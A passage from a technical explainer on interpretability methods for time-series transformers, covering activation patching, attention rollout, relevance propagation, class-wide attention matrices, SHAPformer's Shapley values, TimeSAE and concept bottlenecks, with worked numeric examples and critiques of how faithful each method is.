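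The first layer had the largest effect in both pairs, but the important heads differed. Head 3 had the largest effect in the second pair but one of the smallest in the first, and the rank correlation between the two columns is only about 0.13. Two pairs are too few to identify a fixed group of heads that recognises speakers. The test also favours the first layer, because the two later layers can still process whatever the researcher copies into it.

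Kalnāre and colleagues patched head outputs only from the correctly classified recording into the misclassified one. This shows that a head's output can be enough to correct a prediction. Patching in the other direction would show whether a correct prediction depends on that output.

### Comparing patching with attention

Next, Kalnāre and colleagues replaced the output of head 6 one frame at a time. The replacement raised the probability by more than 0.05 at each of frames 1, 16, 21 and 23, but changed it by less than 0.01 at more than half of the frames. The 25 effects add up to 0.43, compared with 0.68 when the whole head's output is replaced, and the researchers attribute the gap to interactions between frames.

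The probability scale could produce such a gap by itself, since the same change in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), moves a probability less near 0 than near 0.5. If all 25 frames contributed equally and independently to the log-odds, their separate effects on the probability would add up to only about 0.35. Combining the strongest patches from all heads and frames gave better evidence of interaction. Five patches raised the probability to 0.540, but adding the sixth lowered it to 0.478, although that patch had raised it when applied alone.

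To compare patching with attention, Kalnāre and colleagues averaged the weights that each frame receives from all frames in head 6. This attention saliency was high at a few frames, mostly near the end, so it overlapped with the patching effects at frames 21 and 23, but less clearly with those at frames 1 and 16. They compared the two by eye and did not score the agreement.

A score would have been hard to interpret, because saliency describes a column of the attention map, while patching a frame's output changes the result of a row. A bright column for frame 21 means other frames attend strongly to it. The output at frame 21 mixes value vectors from the whole recording, so a large patching effect there could come from information in frame 5. The paper's causal graphs still include an arrow from the input frame to the head for each such effect.

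Padding may also explain some of the activity near the end, because many of the recordings are shorter than 25 frames. A padded frame contains no sound, but attention can carry information from other frames to its position, and the maximum over time can pick it up. Kalnāre and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

A head's output depends on both its attention weights and its value vectors, so the published experiment doesn't show whether the model misclassified the recording because the head attended to the wrong frames or because the frames contained misleading information. Patching could test the attention map more directly by copying only the attention weights of head 6 and keeping the second recording's own value vectors.

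### Attention rollout

Patching takes a separate run for every component. In 2020, Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout, a correction for language models that needs much less computation. It uses only the attention maps to estimate how much each original input contributes to a token after several layers of mixing.

Take a model with two layers and two tokens, a morning patch and an evening patch. The first row of each map belongs to the morning patch:

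A₁ = [0.2 0.8; 0.4 0.6]

A₂ = [0.9 0.1; 0.5 0.5]

The morning patch draws heavily on the evening in the first layer, so its final state depends on both periods. The second-layer map alone does not show this, because in that layer the morning patch gives itself a weight of 0.9.

Rollout first accounts for the residual connection by assuming that half of each token comes from its own previous state. It averages each map with the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

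Ã₁ = [0.6 0.4; 0.2 0.8]

Ã₂ = [0.95 0.05; 0.25 0.75]

It then multiplies the matrices, with the later layer on the left:

Ã₂Ã₁ = [0.58 0.42; 0.30 0.70]

The evening's share of the final morning token is 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.42. The first term is the share that reached the token through its own earlier state, and the second is the share that came through the evening token. Rollout multiplies in any further layers the same way. If a layer has several heads, rollout usually averages their maps before multiplying.

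Rollout corrects the mistake of treating a deep token as if it were still the original input at that position. The assumption about the residual connection strongly affects the answer, however:

| Assumed share of the residual connection | Morning | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| One half (standard rollout) | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Ten elevenths | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The last row would apply to a model in which the vector carried past the attention heads by the residual connection is ten times as long as the vector the heads add. One cannot tell from the maps alone which row is right.

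Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout agreed with gradients, and with the effect of blanking out words, better than raw attention did. But rollout still leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, and averaging the heads gives a head that contributes little the same weight as one that contributes a lot. It also assigns each input the same share for every possible output, so it cannot show, for example, which readings favour one diagnosis over another.

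### Relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues introduced relevance propagation for image classifiers in 2015. It divides the score of the class being explained among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, and so on back to the input. A unit that contributed more to a sum receives more of the relevance.

Suppose an attention head gives two patches the weights 0.9 and 0.1, and their value vectors are the single numbers 0.1 and 2. The patches contribute 0.09 and 0.2 to the head's output of 0.29, so they receive 31% and 69% of its relevance, even though the first patch has the larger weight. Dividing relevance this way corrects for the size of the value vectors. The full procedure also covers the feed-forward networks and the residual connections.

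This simple rule treats the attention weights as constants. But a token can also matter by changing the weights, for example when a spike in one patch makes a head give more weight to another. Achtibat and colleagues added rules for the softmax in 2024 to account for this effect. Earlier, in 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf combined relevance with gradients for the chosen class, then multiplied the results across layers as in rollout.

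Relevance is still hard to assign when contributions nearly cancel. If the pump model subtracts a wall temperature of 38 degrees from a casing temperature of 40, the result is 2. Dividing the result's relevance in proportion to each contribution gives the casing 20 times the total and the wall −19 times. Both values are correctly nonzero, since the model uses both sensors, but a small change in either reading alters them greatly. Practical rules limit these swings, but different rules can produce different maps for the same prediction.

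### Attention collected over a whole class

Rollout and relevance propagation explain one input at a time. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2023), in *Extracting Interpretable Local and Global Representations from Attention on Time Series*, collect attention across all training series in a class. They first replace each reading with one of a few symbols, such as low, middle or high, and train a transformer on the symbols. For each series, they then combine the maps from all heads and layers into one by taking the sum or maximum of each cell across them.

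Every class has a matrix for each ordered pair of symbols. If a low reading at step 40 attends to a high reading at step 10 with a combined weight of 0.6, the method adds 0.6 to the cell for steps 40 and 10 in that class's low-to-high matrix. With three symbols and 60 steps, a class has nine matrices of 3,600 cells. A condensed version stores only how strongly the series of a class attend to each symbol at each step, which takes 180 numbers. In one of the paper's examples, this version distinguishes series that fall slowly from series that fall suddenly.

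Schwenke and Atzmueller test the matrices by using them as a classifier. For a new series, the classifier looks up every pair of symbols in the series, adds the stored weights for each class, and divides each sum by the highest total possible for that class. It then predicts the class with the largest result. They measure fidelity as the share of series for which this classifier and the transformer predict the same class.

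In a related method, they delete the readings that receive little attention, fill the gaps by interpolation and train a new transformer on the simplified series. They report that their methods made the data much simpler, captured many of the original model's core decisions and performed similarly. They also disclose that an error in their earlier code had restricted the lookups to the highest and lowest symbols.

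Collecting many series reduces the risk of choosing an unusual example, but good classification does not show that the attention weights are informative. If all weights were equal, summing them would count how often each pair of symbols occurs at each pair of positions, and those counts might classify well too. Schwenke and Atzmueller also use a version that divides the sums by the number of occurrences, though they warn that it can exaggerate outliers. A comparison with matrices built from equal weights would show how much the learned attention adds.

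The retraining test measures whether the remaining readings are enough for the task, but not whether the original model relied on them. In a smooth series, interpolation can also restore much of what the researcher deleted. The class matrices depend on events occurring at similar times, because an abnormal heartbeat that can appear anywhere in a recording would spread over many cells.

### Shapley values from a model trained with gaps

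Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, use attention to control which inputs a model can access and do not interpret the attention weights. They calculate Shapley values, which in game theory divide a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are groups of inputs and the result is the forecast. A group's Shapley value is the average change in the forecast from adding that group to those already present, over all possible orders of adding the groups.

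Suppose the pump model's alarm score is 0 without either sensor, 0.3 with the casing sensor alone, 0 with the wall sensor alone and 0.9 with both. The casing sensor raises the score by 0.3 if it is added first and by 0.9 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.6. The wall sensor raises it by 0 or 0.6, so its value is 0.3. The two values add up to the full score of 0.9. Removing one sensor at a time gives effects of 0.9 and 0.6, which add up to more than the score because each includes the benefit of combining the two.

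An ordinary model cannot run with missing inputs, so most methods fill the gaps with sampled or average values, which may create impossible series. SHAPformer, a model by Hertel and colleagues, instead excludes an input by setting its attention scores to minus infinity, which makes its attention weights zero. During training, each group of inputs has a 50% chance of being absent, so the model learns to forecast from incomplete data and avoids the unfamiliar inputs that complicate most masking tests.

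SHAPformer forecasts a week of hourly electricity load from the previous week. It divides its inputs into one group for each of the seven past days and six or seven groups for variables such as temperature and holidays. With 13 groups, each explanation requires running the model on all 8,192 subsets.

In their main test, Hertel and colleagues simulated 120,000 series and calculated Shapley values for the equations that generated them. SHAPformer's values were close to these, except that it underestimated the effect of the month. It gave almost no importance to two variables that were pure noise. This is strong evidence that the model learned the right dependencies and that its explanations reveal them. However, the test compares the explanations with the process that generated the data, and the researchers acknowledge that an explanation can be true to the data without being true to a particular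 model. The reason to think the values are also faithful to SHAPformer is that each one comes from running the model with and without the group.

The accuracy cost is small, but training takes much longer:

| | Ordinary transformer | SHAPformer |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast error, simulated data | 0.059 | 0.060 |
| Forecast error, real load (megawatts) | 263.1 | 265.9 |
| Time per explanation, simulated data | 1,124 s | 21.9 s |
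| Time per explanation, real load | 484 s | 0.6 s |

The explanation times for the ordinary transformer come from a standard method that samples the missing inputs. A faster version that uses the same groups as SHAPformer needed 7.8 and 3.5 seconds, so it was faster than SHAPformer on the simulated data. By the paper's figures, SHAPformer took about 12 times as long to train as the ordinary transformer on simulated data and 13 times as long on real load. Each additional group doubles the number of subsets.

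SHAPformer explains only its own forecasts, so it cannot be used to explain a transformer already in use. On the real load data, it relied most on past load, while the explanations of the ordinary transformer emphasised the hour and the day of the week. This difference may partly come from training with gaps, which leads a model to spread its reliance over related inputs. Grouping inputs also limits the detail, since a value for a whole day does not show which hour mattered.

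### Concepts learned from a model's inputs and outputs

*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) explains an existing model without changing it or using its internals. It trains a separate sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each series with a few active features, called concepts, and then reconstructs the series from them. Part of the training objective requires the original model to give nearly the same output for the reconstructed series as for the real one. Another part compares the effects of changing different concepts.

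TimeSAE explains a prediction by switching off the relevant concepts, reconstructing the series without them and measuring the squared change in the model's output. It scored highest on three of five datasets. CounTS, an earlier method, scored slightly higher on the other two, which were heart recordings (1.86 against 1.78) and long jumps (1.89 against 1.86).

This score is a flawed measure of faithfulness because it compares the output for the original series with the output for the altered reconstruction, so some of the change could come from poor reconstruction. Comparing the outputs for the reconstructions with and without the concepts would remove that part. In a comparison of autoencoder designs, the one with the largest reconstruction error had the lowest score, so the flaw probably does not explain TimeSAE's high results. A control that switches off the same number of randomly chosen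 concepts would still be useful.

A test on simulated series provides better evidence. Oublal and colleagues made 200 changes to the true factors behind the series, such as the shape of a spike or the interval between spikes, and measured how the model responded. They then estimated each effect by changing concepts in the autoencoder. The estimated and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.94. They also prove that the estimates rank two changes correctly if the total error is less than half the difference between their true effects. This condition is hard to check on real data because the true effects are unknown.

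TimeSAE does not change the original model, so the model keeps its accuracy. Training the autoencoder requires a large, representative dataset and carefully chosen settings. After training, an explanation takes 4 to 5 milliseconds according to the paper's table, or 0.8 to 4 according to its text, compared with at least 300 for integrated gradients. The reported training times are much less consistent, so they are not a usable estimate.

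TimeSAE never examines the model's attention, so it cannot confirm or reject a bright cell in the attention map. Kalnāre and colleagues placed a sparse autoencoder inside their vowel classifier, after the first layer's feed-forward network. The recordings that most strongly activated one of the autoencoder's features all came from the same speaker and had peaks in three channels and a dip in a fourth at about the same time. The researchers did not test whether changing the feature changed the prediction, so the result shows only that the classifier encodes the pattern.

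### Training with named concepts

TimeSAE learns concepts without names, and Oublal and colleagues match them to human terms after training, using examples with and without the named property. In the concept bottleneck design that Koh and colleagues introduced for images in 2020, people choose and label the concepts before training, and the model predicts those concepts before it predicts the target. Someone can then correct a concept and see whether the target prediction changes.

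In 2024, Van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema adapted this approach to Autoformer, a forecasting transformer. They added a term to the training loss that encourages similarity between internal representations and chosen concepts, such as the time of day or the output of a simple linear forecaster. They reported that accuracy stayed mostly the same. They also corrected forecasts after a shift in the data's timing by altering the time concept, without retraining the model.

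That intervention is better evidence of faithfulness than the resemblance the model is trained to produce. A representation can resemble the time of day and also carry other information, or later layers can fail to use it. If a residual connection bypasses the bottleneck, the model can base its forecast on information that doesn't pass through the bottleneck. The method also requires knowing the relevant factors in advance and having data on them. For the pump, that would mean records of bearing wear, which an operator may have only for machines that engineers have taken apart.
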